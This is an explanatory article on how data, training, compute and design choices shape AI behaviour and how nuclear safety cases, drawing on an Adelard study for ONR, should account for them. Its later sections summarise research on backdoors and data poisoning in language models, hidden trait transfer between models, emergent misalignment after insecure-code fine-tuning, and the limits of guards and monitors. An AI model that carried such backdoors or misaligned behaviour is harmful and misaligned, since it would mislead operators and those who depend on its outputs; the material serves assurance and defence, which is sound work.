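# How data, training, compute and design choices shape AI behaviour, and how safety assurance should account for them

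## Upstream activities and the system an AI works in

In AI safety assurance, an upstream activity is work that affects an AI system's behaviour but is done separately from using the system. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study of AI in nuclear operations, lists four such activities: data, training, compute provision and AI design strategy. The British safety consultancy Adelard wrote the study for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Great Britain. Adelard asks organisations that want to use AI to describe these four activities, along with the finished product, when they work out how the product could cause harm.

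### Making a machine-learning model

Most current AI uses machine learning, in which developers have a computer fit a model to examples instead of writing the rules for a task themselves. Weld inspection is one example, and one of the two uses discussed in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which reports on a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through AI proposals together. The model has to classify a weld as sound or flawed from an inspector's radiograph.

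The developers start with radiographs that experts have labelled. The model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The formula turns the pixels of an image into a score between 0 and 1, which can represent the probability that the weld is flawed. Before training, the weights are more or less random, so the scores are useless.

Training improves the scores by way of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. A common choice for a weld labelled "flawed" is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the model's score. A score of 0.2 on that weld gives a loss of 1.61, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.11. (For a weld labelled "sound" the loss is −ln(1 − *p*).) The training program works out how the average loss *L* over a batch of examples would change if each weight *w* rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in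 the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η*, the learning rate, is a step size that the developers choose. The program repeats the step thousands or millions of times. Nobody writes down what a crack looks like. Whatever the model uses instead of a definition comes from the labelled images and the procedure that fitted the weights to them.

In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples. In unsupervised learning, the training program looks for structure in unlabelled examples. In reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward, which is a score for results, and training changes the model's weights to increase it. In each case, developers normally hold back some examples as validation data, to check progress during training, and others as test data, to judge the finished model. Developers can also start with a pre-trained model, which someone,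 usually another organisation, has already trained. They can use it as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

When training ends, the developers usually freeze the model's weights and put it to use. The model then scores new radiographs without its weights changing. Adelard assumes this arrangement through most of its study, but calls the result a "pre-trained system", using "pre-trained" in a slightly different sense from the one above.

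### Hazards and safety cases

A hazard here means a state of the system that could lead to harm. One hazard for the weld model is a cracked weld in service that the plant's records show as sound. A wrong score from the model could cause that state, though a second inspection might still prevent it. ONR's *Glossary of terms* (2026), part of a draft of the regulator's assessment principles, defines a hazard more broadly as the potential for harm that lies in some property of a thing. Radioactive material is a hazard by that definition even when everything is working. The narrower definition is more useful for AI because an analyst can start from a state of the system and trace its causes.

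A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the draft that contains the glossary, explains that nobody in Britain may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR, and that condition 23 of the standard licence requires an adequate safety case. A safety case is mainly for the operator's own managers, designers and plant staff, and it leads from claims through arguments to evidence. In the mock cases that ONR and its partners drew up for the sandboxing project, the main claims were that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

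With conventional software, engineers support the second of those claims partly through traceability, which lets them follow a requirement to the part of the design that meets it and a failure back to its cause. Adelard argues that a learned model breaks this trail. The written requirement tends to be brief, such as identifying humans within an image, and the examples supply the detail, so that "the training data therefore provides the specification of the AI system." If the examples differ from what the designer had in mind, a reviewer can't find the difference in any line of code. An assessor who wants to know why the model behaves as it does has to look to the work that produced its weights.

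### The Adelard report and its standing

Adelard, part of the NCC Group, had advised ONR on AI before. In 2020 it reviewed the effect of machine learning on nuclear regulation. It also wrote mock safety, security and environment cases for an earlier trial. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes that trial. The new study, document D/1470, went through drafts from April 2025 and reached version 3.0 on 4 March 2026.

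Its central term is "AI-modulated system", which Adelard uses for the whole sociotechnical system, including people and procedures as well as equipment, in which an AI component shapes or influences behaviour. The development process and other upstream activities are part of this system. Adelard avoids the more familiar "AI-enabled system" because "enabled" sounds favourable and presupposes that the AI brings a benefit before anyone has shown that it does. A safety case is supposed to establish that the system is acceptable, so the system's name should not assume part of that conclusion.

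The study is commissioned research and is not legally binding. According to ONR's *Regulatory Research Strategy* (2019), the regulator's power to commission and publish such work comes from section 88 of the Energy Act 2013. An operator does not break a licence condition merely by leaving upstream activities out of a system model, but an inspector may still find the resulting safety case inadequate. ONR explains that even the assessment principles its inspectors apply are mostly guidance, with only occasional statements of law, and Adelard's advice has less legal standing than those principles.

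Under the same contract, Adelard wrote a companion document, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which suggests a programme of work for ONR. The programme has three overlapping phases, from finding the gaps (one to two years) to a mature approach for complex systems (three to ten years). Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first phase. One of the route map's eleven research priorities is how to manage the risks that come with learning data, particularly over the long term.

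The sandboxing project ended on 31 March 2026. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with the existing framework, but said its findings are not a formal regulatory position. When it published them in May, ONR (2026) announced a handbook for later projects of this kind and a review in a year's time.

ONR is also revising its assessment principles. According to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), consultation on the new edition ran from 27 July to 18 September, with the final text expected in December 2026. One passage in the draft covers the use of AI to write safety cases, which is a separate matter from the use of AI in the plant. ONR expects the owner to oversee any AI-generated content and to tell readers where AI had a substantial influence.

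### The ecosystem model

Adelard's ecosystem model is a checklist of the elements that an AI-modulated system may contain. Its core consists of two overlapping regions, one covering AI design and the other covering runtime, when the system is operating.

| Part of the model | Main elements |
|---|---|
| Design only | Training data, model design, training, human factors work, analysis of tasks and roles, designers, staff who verify and validate |
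| Design and runtime | The trained AI model, the AI component around it, monitoring and safeguards |
| Runtime only | Operators, user interfaces, sensors, actuators, other IT systems, data sources and the people who fill them, the physical environment, people whom the system affects |
| Wider AI-modulated system | Requirements, pre-trained models, commercial AI systems, AI providers, cloud and compute services, assurance and governance, the safety case |
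| External influences | Regulation and policy, ethical frameworks, the public |

The "AI component" is the technology that connects the bare model to everything else. For the weld model, it would include the software that feeds in radiographs and displays the scores. The overlap in the second row is where design work carries over into operation, because the weights produced by training are the same ones that score welds in use.

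Adelard says the relationships between the elements vary from one system to another, so it does not draw them. Instead, it leaves each organisation to build its own detailed model as the basis for hazard analysis. It wants that model to include the flow of information and decisions, the interfaces where misunderstandings could arise, and the upstream activities "that will significantly affect the behaviour of the AI element". The report gives separate practical advice on how far to extend the model.

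### The four activities defined

Adelard gives the four activities as a short list in brackets. The definitions below fill them out, largely from the elements in its tables.

Data work is gathering, choosing, cleaning and labelling the examples used to train and test a model. These include examples from outside sources, such as those used to train a pre-trained model. Data work also includes preparing any stored material that the finished model consults.

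Training is the procedure that turns examples into weights. It includes choosing the loss or reward, choosing settings such as the learning rate, and deciding when to stop. It also includes fine-tuning and any later retraining.

Compute provision means supplying and configuring the hardware, numerical software and hosting used to train, test and run a model. The operator may own the machines or rent them from a cloud company.

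AI design strategy is the set of decisions about what the AI is for, what it may decide, what kind of model and sensors it uses, and what people and safeguards do around it. Developers make many of these decisions before any model exists. For example, if they decide that the weld model will only advise an inspector, that limits the harm a wrong score can cause, however well the model is trained.

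The boundaries between these activities are not always sharp. Adelard puts the selection of hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix by hand, under model design, while the learning rate, which is a hyperparameter, appears above under training. For a hazard analysis, it matters more that somebody examines the setting than which heading it falls under.

### Two senses of "upstream"

"Upstream" can mean that work happens before the system goes into use, or that it influences what the system does, whenever the work takes place. A training run that finished before delivery is upstream in both senses. Adelard's wording suggests both. It describes upstream activities as those that "govern the behaviour of the system", which refers to influence, but it also places AI design early in the lifecycle, which refers to time. In three cases, work is upstream in only one of these senses.

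Suppose a control-room assistant, built on a language model, answers operators' questions by searching the plant's written procedures. An engineer files a revised procedure on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the assistant gives a different answer with the same weights. The revision is an upstream influence because it was written and filed outside the moment of use and changed the answer. This is so even though it came after all of the training and Adelard's tables list data sources under runtime. The operator's question also changes the answer, but asking it is the use itself, so the question counts as an input, as does a live temperature reading. A shift log that engineers update every few minutes is a borderline case. It probably matters little whether an analyst treats the log as upstream or as an input, provided that it appears in the system model.

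The second case is a system that keeps learning in service, so that data from operation continually alters its weights. If "upstream" means "before use", it excludes the training that happens in service, even though that training is what makes such a system hard to assess. If it means influence, the same record can first be the input to a decision and later a training example that shapes the next one. Adelard notes that a safety case for such a system would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, and considers this infeasible in most cases. The ONR sandboxing project left continuous learning out of its scope.

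The servers that run a finished model operate at the same time as the model, so they are not upstream in time. Yet the operator or a cloud company chose and configured them beforehand and may reconfigure them at any time, and a server that returns an answer too late can defeat a safety function even if the weights contain no error. This case is also the best evidence of what Adelard meant by "upstream". Adelard's list of upstream activities includes compute provision, and its table entry for cloud and compute services concerns hosting the AI technology, in-house or with a third party. A purely temporal reading would exclude much of that.

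From here on, "upstream" describes anything that influences behaviour from outside the moment of use. A system model is meant to show how the system could cause harm, so an analyst tracing a hazard needs to reach all of its causes, including those that arose last week. This definition covers more activities, and Adelard's word "significantly" narrows the range somewhat without settling where to stop. Dates still have some practical importance, because a buyer can inspect a server that is running today but can study a training run that ended two years ago only through its results and whatever records the developer kept.

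## The argument for examining how an AI was made, and the objections

Training records cost money to keep and to study, and a supplier may not want to hand them over, so an assessor who asks for them needs a reason. Adelard doesn't lay its reason out step by step, but its study contains the pieces of an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Upstream activities largely fix the behaviour of a learned model.
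2. Nobody can inspect the finished model to check that it carries the designers' intent, because the usual chain from requirement to design feature is missing.
3. Tests sample too little of the input space, and behaviour between the tested points is unpredictable.
4. Therefore, assurance needs evidence about how the developers made the model.

This is an argument by elimination. If neither inspection nor testing can settle what a model will do, an assessor has to rely on how it was made, and premise 1 provides the link between how a model is made and how it behaves. An argument by elimination can fail if it leaves out an option, and the last objection below concerns one that this argument omits.

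Premise 1 is the least controversial, and the next four sections give the evidence for it. On its own it proves little, because it is also true of ordinary software. Programmers decide what a payroll program does before anyone runs it, but a reviewer can read the program, and so seldom has to ask what examples the programmers had in mind. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nobody can read a learned model this way.

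### Reading a program and reading a model

Suppose a plant needs an alarm that sounds when the coolant temperature passes 320 °C. This requirement leads to a specification, which names the sensor and the limit, and the specification leads to a line of code that compares the reading with 320. If a programmer has typed 230 by mistake, a reviewer can find the line, correct it and show that the rest of the program is unaffected. If the alarm fails in service, an engineer can trace the failure back to that line.

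The weld model's errors cannot be traced in this way. An engineer can read every number in the file of weights, but if the model passes a cracked weld, there is usually no single weight that caused the error. Adelard considers even the word "fault" contestable here and uses "error" for any behaviour that departs from the design intent. Errors are also harder to repair, because retraining the model with more images of the missed crack changes its behaviour across all inputs and may introduce errors on welds that it used to score correctly.

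In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide the checking of conventional software into three tasks. Engineers show that the specification meets the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything in the implementation that does not come from the requirements is harmless, such as the rest of a software library that programmers installed for one function. All three tasks are difficult for the weld model, because its detailed specification is a set of labelled images and nobody can sort its weights into those that serve the requirement and those that don't.

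How far this holds depends on the model. A small decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, is fairly easy to read, though it may perform worse than a neural network. Researchers have also begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2025 that this work was still some way from providing the understanding that assurance requires. If researchers reached that understanding for some class of models, premise 2 would be false for that class, and the case for studying those models' training records would be much weaker.

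### What tests leave open

A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 different forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of those images are noise that no inspector would submit, but there are still far too many plausible radiographs to try them all.

Conventional software can have an enormous input space too, so testers concentrate on boundaries. For the temperature alarm they might try 319, 320 and 321 °C and infer the rest, because they know that the code makes a single comparison and won't treat 250 differently from 319. Adelard points out that this inference needs boundaries that testers can identify and predictable behaviour between them, and that a learned model may have neither. Bloomfield and Rushby describe alterations to an image that a person cannot see but that make a classifier change its answer, and small stickers that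 make it misread a traffic sign. These are deliberate attacks, and ordinary radiographs may never contain anything like them, but they show that a correct answer on one image guarantees little about a nearly identical one.

The test images can also have the same gap as the training images. If the developers took both sets from one collection, and all of it came from one scanner, a high score is no evidence about performance on images from another scanner. The assessor can't discover this from the score, so interpreting even a test result requires some upstream evidence, in this case about how the developers collected the images.

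Premise 3 is weaker for undemanding uses. Bloomfield and Rushby allow that direct testing might support a claim of about one failure in a thousand demands, if testers draw their cases at random from realistic use and know the right answer to each. A tool that sorts maintenance photographs may need nothing more. Critical systems would need an impossible number of tests, so engineers have traditionally examined their design and construction and combined what they learn with a feasible amount of testing. The argument's conclusion extends this practice to AI. However, engineers who review aircraft software come to understand almost completely how it works, and they learn much less about an AI by reviewing its training records.

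### Objection A: the weights settle the outputs

A trained model is a mathematical function. With the same weights, the same image and the same software and hardware, it normally returns the same score, whoever trained it and on whatever data. History can affect behaviour only by way of the weights, so it seems that anyone who has the weights has everything. In terms of probability, let *f* be what the model does on every possible input, *w* its weights and *h* its history. Then

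P(*f* | *w*, *h*) = P(*f* | *w*)

and once *w* is known, *h* adds nothing.

The equation holds for someone who can work out *f* from *w*. Assessors can't do this, even if they have the whole file. They know the model's behaviour only from a finite set of test results, *t*, so the relevant probabilities for them are P(safe | *t*, *h*) and P(safe | *t*), which may differ.

Suppose two suppliers each deliver a weld model, and both models pass the same thousand tests. One supplier's record shows that its own staff trained the model from scratch on radiographs that experienced inspectors had labelled. The other's shows that an employee downloaded a pre-trained model from an anonymous account and fine-tuned it. The assessor has good reason to trust the downloaded model less. Adelard warns that models without provenance may contain backdoors, which cause wrong behaviour only in specific circumstances,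 such as when a certain mark appears in the corner of an image. The tests would probably miss such a backdoor, because a thousand ordinary radiographs are unlikely to include the mark.

Now a technician compares the two files and finds that they are identical. The assessor must give both the same verdict, and to that extent the objection is correct. But the comparison does not show whether the weights contain a backdoor, so it does not settle what the verdict should be. Two separate training runs would almost never produce the same millions of numbers, so the files must share an origin and at least one of the records must be wrong. Until the assessor finds out which, both files remain suspect, so history still affects the assessment even though the assessor has every weight.

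Knowing where training data came from can matter even after someone has checked it line by line. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, had a "teacher" language model that favoured owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those sequences. The student came to favour owls too. Misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers want, could pass between models in the same way. The 2026 *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that the effect persists when researchers remove references to the trait. Someone who knew which model had produced the data would know what to test for, even though the data would look like nothing but numbers.

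*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary prose. Training on paraphrases from a biased model raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Filtering the content therefore looks insufficient, but tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it may still work.

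This evidence calls for caution because it comes mainly from teachers and students built on the same model. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the traits are also simple and the mechanism is unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. If that is correct, the danger is narrower than it first appeared, and an assessor would want to know whether the developers had used LoRA, which is another fact about how they made the model.

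### Objection B: a good process does not guarantee a good product

In the British nuclear industry, the case for a computer-based system rests on "production excellence", a demonstration that the developers worked well from specification to commissioning, and on independent checks of the result. Production excellence is strong evidence for conventional software because each stage of development catches mistakes from the stage before. Adelard concedes that this is unlikely to work for most machine-learning models, because nobody can trace the design intent through to the weights and find where the model departs from it. It also finds it hard to define good practice, because AI development is often experimental and varies with the data, the algorithm and the available resources.

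This concession could undermine the whole argument, which was that training records are worth consulting because the weights are opaque. If the weights are so opaque that nobody can tell how the data changed them, a record of the data won't reveal much about behaviour either.

The objection succeeds against the idea that a clean record should earn a model much trust. A record that exposes a problem can be worth a good deal more, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that one weld model in ten is unsafe, and that assessors find something wrong in the records of 30% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a bad record raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 40%:

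(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.4

A clean record lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only from 10% to about 7.6%. The effect is so lopsided because most of the unsafe models in this example have records in which nobody can spot the problem, which is roughly what we should expect if good practice can't keep errors out.

Testers can also use records to decide what to test. If the developers had only a dozen radiographs of one type of joint, testers can concentrate on that joint. They can do this without a theory of how each image changes the weights, because it requires only rough regularities, such as Adelard's observation that a model is likely to perform better on inputs that were common in its training data.

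### Objection C: harm depends on the setting

A humanoid robot in a care home and an identical one in a factory pose different dangers. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use this example to argue that engineers must assess risk in the context of use. In the care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so its designers would limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. An assessor could study how the robot was trained without learning either of these things.

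McDermid and colleagues, at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, use "upstream" to mean the safety work of companies that develop general-purpose models, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. "Downstream" safety is the traditional engineering of a product in its setting. Adelard uses "upstream" differently, so McDermid and colleagues are not arguing against the study of data, training, compute provision or design strategy, but their point about context applies to these as well. One of them advised on an electric motor that car makers could fit at each wheel or on an axle. Analysing every possible arrangement proved harder than analysing one actual design, and anyone trying to show that a model is safe for all purposes faces the same problem on a larger scale.

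Aviation seems to support them. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. It also reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify a system against its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were at fault, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose developers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. This suggests that effort spent on training records might do more good if spent on working out what the AI has to do and the consequences if it fails.

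I would be wrong to carry that record straight over to AI, however.

 

Aircraft software has a good record partly because the industry verifies it slowly and at great expense. Verification is one of the steps that Bloomfield and Rushby consider difficult for learned models.

The setting also determines which upstream facts matter. McDermid and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car would plan unsafe paths because of differences between French and German roads. To answer, an engineer has to know which road signs the training data included. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), another York paper, proposes a safety case for the whole system and its social context, but keeps a separate argument about the model that has to justify the training and test data. One of its examples is an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The AI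 might unnecessarily recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose pressure is already high. Developers can reduce this hazard by penalising the model for such recommendations during training. An assessor needs clinical knowledge to identify the hazard, and information about training to know whether the developers applied the penalty. Objection C is therefore a good reason to begin with the hazards in a particular setting and trace each one back to the upstream choices that affect it.

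### Objection D: trust the model as little as possible

The argument by elimination leaves out an option that engineers have long used, which is to build safe systems from parts they don't trust. Bloomfield and Rushby compare AI with "software of uncertain pedigree", which engineers have used in critical applications without knowing much about its origins. Their approach, which they call the dependability perspective, surrounds the AI with simpler components, or guards, that check its behaviour and step in when necessary.

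Suppose an AI flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it approaches the edge. If those two systems work, the drone stays in that airspace whatever the AI does, and an assessor can accept the safety claim without knowing anything about the AI's training data. Adelard itself expects the justification for using AI to rest mainly on the wider system.

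The approach is harder to apply when the guard has to perceive its surroundings. A guard that keeps a self-driving car away from pedestrians has to know where they are, and that usually takes machine learning. Conventional emergency braking can prevent some forward collisions, but there are many other kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. Once the guard contains a learned model, an assessor has to ask how that model was trained too. Adding a second, different guard helps, although no feasible test can establish that the two will fail independently. Monitors meant to detect unfamiliar inputs have a related weakness because, as Adelard notes, they depend on the training data to define what is familiar.

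A guarded system also has to be worth using. Adelard observes that a guard could keep a random number generator within safe limits too, so the operator still needs evidence that the AI does its job better than the alternatives. The more often the AI makes mistakes, the more often the guard has to intervene, and intervening has drawbacks. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, for example, is disruptive and expensive, which is one reason plants usually have a limitation system that first tries to bring the reactor back within bounds.

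Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives are necessary in practice. They place systems on a spectrum according to how much each system's safety case relies on the AI behaving well.

### What is left of the conclusion

The drone example shows that assurance doesn't always need evidence about how developers made a model. But an assessor does need this evidence when a safety case relies on a learned model behaving well and tests alone can't justify that reliance. The more the case relies on the model, the more of this evidence the assessor needs.

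How closely an assessor needs to examine the weld model's training depends on how the plant uses the model, even if its weights stay the same. If an inspector examines every radiograph before seeing the model's score, the plant still has the protection it had before it bought the AI. A modest check of the training data may then be enough, provided the inspector doesn't abandon correct judgements after seeing the scores. If the inspector examines only the welds that the model flags, nobody looks at a cracked weld that the model scores as sound. The assessor then needs to know which kinds of crack the training images contained, who labelled them, and whether the test images came from the same source.

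## Data: how the choice of examples shapes behaviour

Nobody has as much control over what goes into a set of training examples as they would over a written specification. If every radiograph from one plant carries a stamp in the corner, or if no inspector X-rayed a certain type of joint, those facts become part of the weld model's specification along with the cracks. Training can build into the weights any feature that improves the scores, whether or not the developers meant the model to use it.

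Adelard claims that training data provide the specification. In practice, that specification can contain false clues, omit the events that matter most, or include examples that somebody planted. The examples can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that none of them mentions.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it. In a well-known example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%).

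The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A network trained on pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Oddly, it also did worse when tested on each of the two original hospitals separately, reaching 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

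The explanation is that the network could raise its score by telling the hospitals apart. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the pool came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given one random pneumonia image and one random other image, it ranks them correctly with probability 0.91 × 0.80, or about 0.73. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so they tie and count for half a point. The expected score is therefore about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a model on their test images, and it scored 0.861.

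A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department's without a single error. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital's archive stored one department's images in inverted colours.

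To test whether uneven disease rates caused the problem, the team built five training pools of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every pool, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate in the training pool | AUC on new images from the same hospitals | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH 9.9%, Mount Sinai 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
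| NIH 9%, Mount Sinai 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH 1%, Mount Sinai 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| NIH 0.1%, Mount Sinai 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The model trained on the balanced pool scored worst on images from the training hospitals and best on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because that collection contained only 39 pneumonia images, but the gap between the two scores is large for every uneven pool and almost zero for the balanced one.

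Adelard mentions a similar case, in which a model learns to read the hospital's name on the image, as an example of overfitting. Zech and colleagues distinguish their networks' weakness from overfitting, and the difference matters for assurance. An overfitted model fits its training images too closely and does badly on new images from the same source, so a held-back test set will detect the problem. Their networks did well on held-back images, and the weakness appeared only on images from elsewhere.

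Even testing a model on images from other hospitals may not reveal a shortcut that works there too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the tube. A model that had learned to find tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

More recent work on chest X-rays suggests that test scores still don't hold reliably on new data. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a model to recognise COVID-19 on images from 9,860 patients. Its AUC was 0.76 on test images from that set and 0.67 on a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution, collected over a longer period. The drop may reflect changes in the patients or the disease rather than a shortcut the model had learned. Either way, a buyer of the weld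 model can't assume that last year's test score holds for this year's radiographs, even at the same plant.

### Gaps, and what filling them distorts

Suppose engineers want a model that detects coolant leaks from a plant's sensor recordings, and one recording in a thousand contains a leak. A model that always answers "no leak" is right 99.9% of the time. Training lowers the average loss over all recordings, so the leaks have little influence on the weights. In 100,000 recordings there are about 100 leaks, and a type of leak that accounts for one in twenty of them appears about five times. Adelard points out that plants often rely most on a safety function during faults and sensor failures, which make up a tiny part of the real data.

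One remedy is oversampling, which means giving rare cases a larger share of the training data than they have in reality. Adelard itself suggests it for leak monitoring. The model may then miss fewer leaks, but its scores no longer match real probabilities. If the developers repeat the leak recordings until they make up half the set, the model learns scores for a world in which every second recording contains a leak. To convert a score back, an engineer has to correct the odds:

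real odds = odds given by the score × (odds of a leak in the plant / odds of a leak in the training set)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The plant's odds are 1 to 999 and the training set's are 1 to 1, so the real odds are 9 to 999, and just under 1% of alarms at that score (about one in 112) would be genuine. A plant may accept that many false alarms if a missed leak is bad enough, but the operators should know to expect them. The correction is easy, but it requires knowing the ratio that the developers used.

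Copying five leak recordings a hundred times also adds no information, and the model may learn details specific to those five, such as the noise of a particular pump. Developers could add recordings of leaks from a test rig instead. But if the rig supplies most of the leaks and the plant supplies nearly all the normal recordings, the sound of the rig becomes a shortcut, as the hospital did in the study by Zech and colleagues. To avoid this, the developers need normal recordings from the rig too.

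Simulation can supply any number of leaks, including some that nobody would stage on a real plant. Adelard worries that even the most detailed simulation simplifies, and that nobody understands well how small differences in data affect the finished model. It therefore expects a model trained only on simulated data to be hard to justify, but accepts simulation as a supplement where real data are weak. If every leak is simulated and every normal recording is real, a model can score perfectly by telling simulated recordings from real ones, without learning to detect leaks. Developers can reduce this risk by simulating normal operation as well, and by keeping some real leaks, however few, for the test set.

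Adelard also considers public and commercial data sets, which tend to be larger and more varied than a plant's own records. Their mix of examples is unlikely to match the plant's, so developers may have to select a suitable subset. This is easier if the seller says where the data came from.

### Contamination

An attacker can add examples to a model's training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Large language models are exposed to it because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

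Researchers used to measure the danger by the share of the training data an attacker controlled, and commonly assumed a fixed percentage such as 0.1%. By that measure, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so an attacker has to write more to reach the same percentage. For a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% is roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

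Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase but behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents failed to create the backdoor, but 250 succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

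The figure of 250 may not carry over to subtler attacks or bigger systems, because gibberish is fairly simple to teach and 13 billion weights is small beside today's largest models. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How fast it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had only three cases and did not draw a general rule.

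Poisoned training data can make a model dangerous even without a trigger phrase. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a widely used training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet did as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a passage from the study reporting that one version of the attack used 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost five dollars to generate and increased harmful content by 4.8%. Tangermann writes that the entire model "falls apart", which seems to overstate an increase of that size, but even a small rise in bad advice is worrying when the usual tests can't detect it.

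It is less clear that a fixed number of documents would be enough for this kind of attack regardless of model size. Clean text is unlikely to contain a made-up trigger phrase, so nothing in it contradicts what the poisoned documents teach. But it does contain many true claims about vaccines that contradict the false ones, so the false claims' share of the text may well matter more.

Alber and colleagues also built a safeguard that needs no knowledge of the training data. It compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as those between drugs and diseases. The safeguard caught 91.9% of harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five of its warnings concerned harmless text. A nuclear operator could use a similar check only on subjects for which such a database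 exists.

### Spread beyond the subject of the data

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour elsewhere, in harmful ways that developers may not expect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on deliberately insecure code, after which the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced it in other conditions too, including reinforcement learning.

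A model trained on examples of bad code can become misaligned more generally, rather than learning only to write bad code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that training can produce only the narrow behaviour with an extra penalty in the loss. Without the penalty, training tends towards general misalignment, which achieves a lower loss and holds up better under small disturbances.

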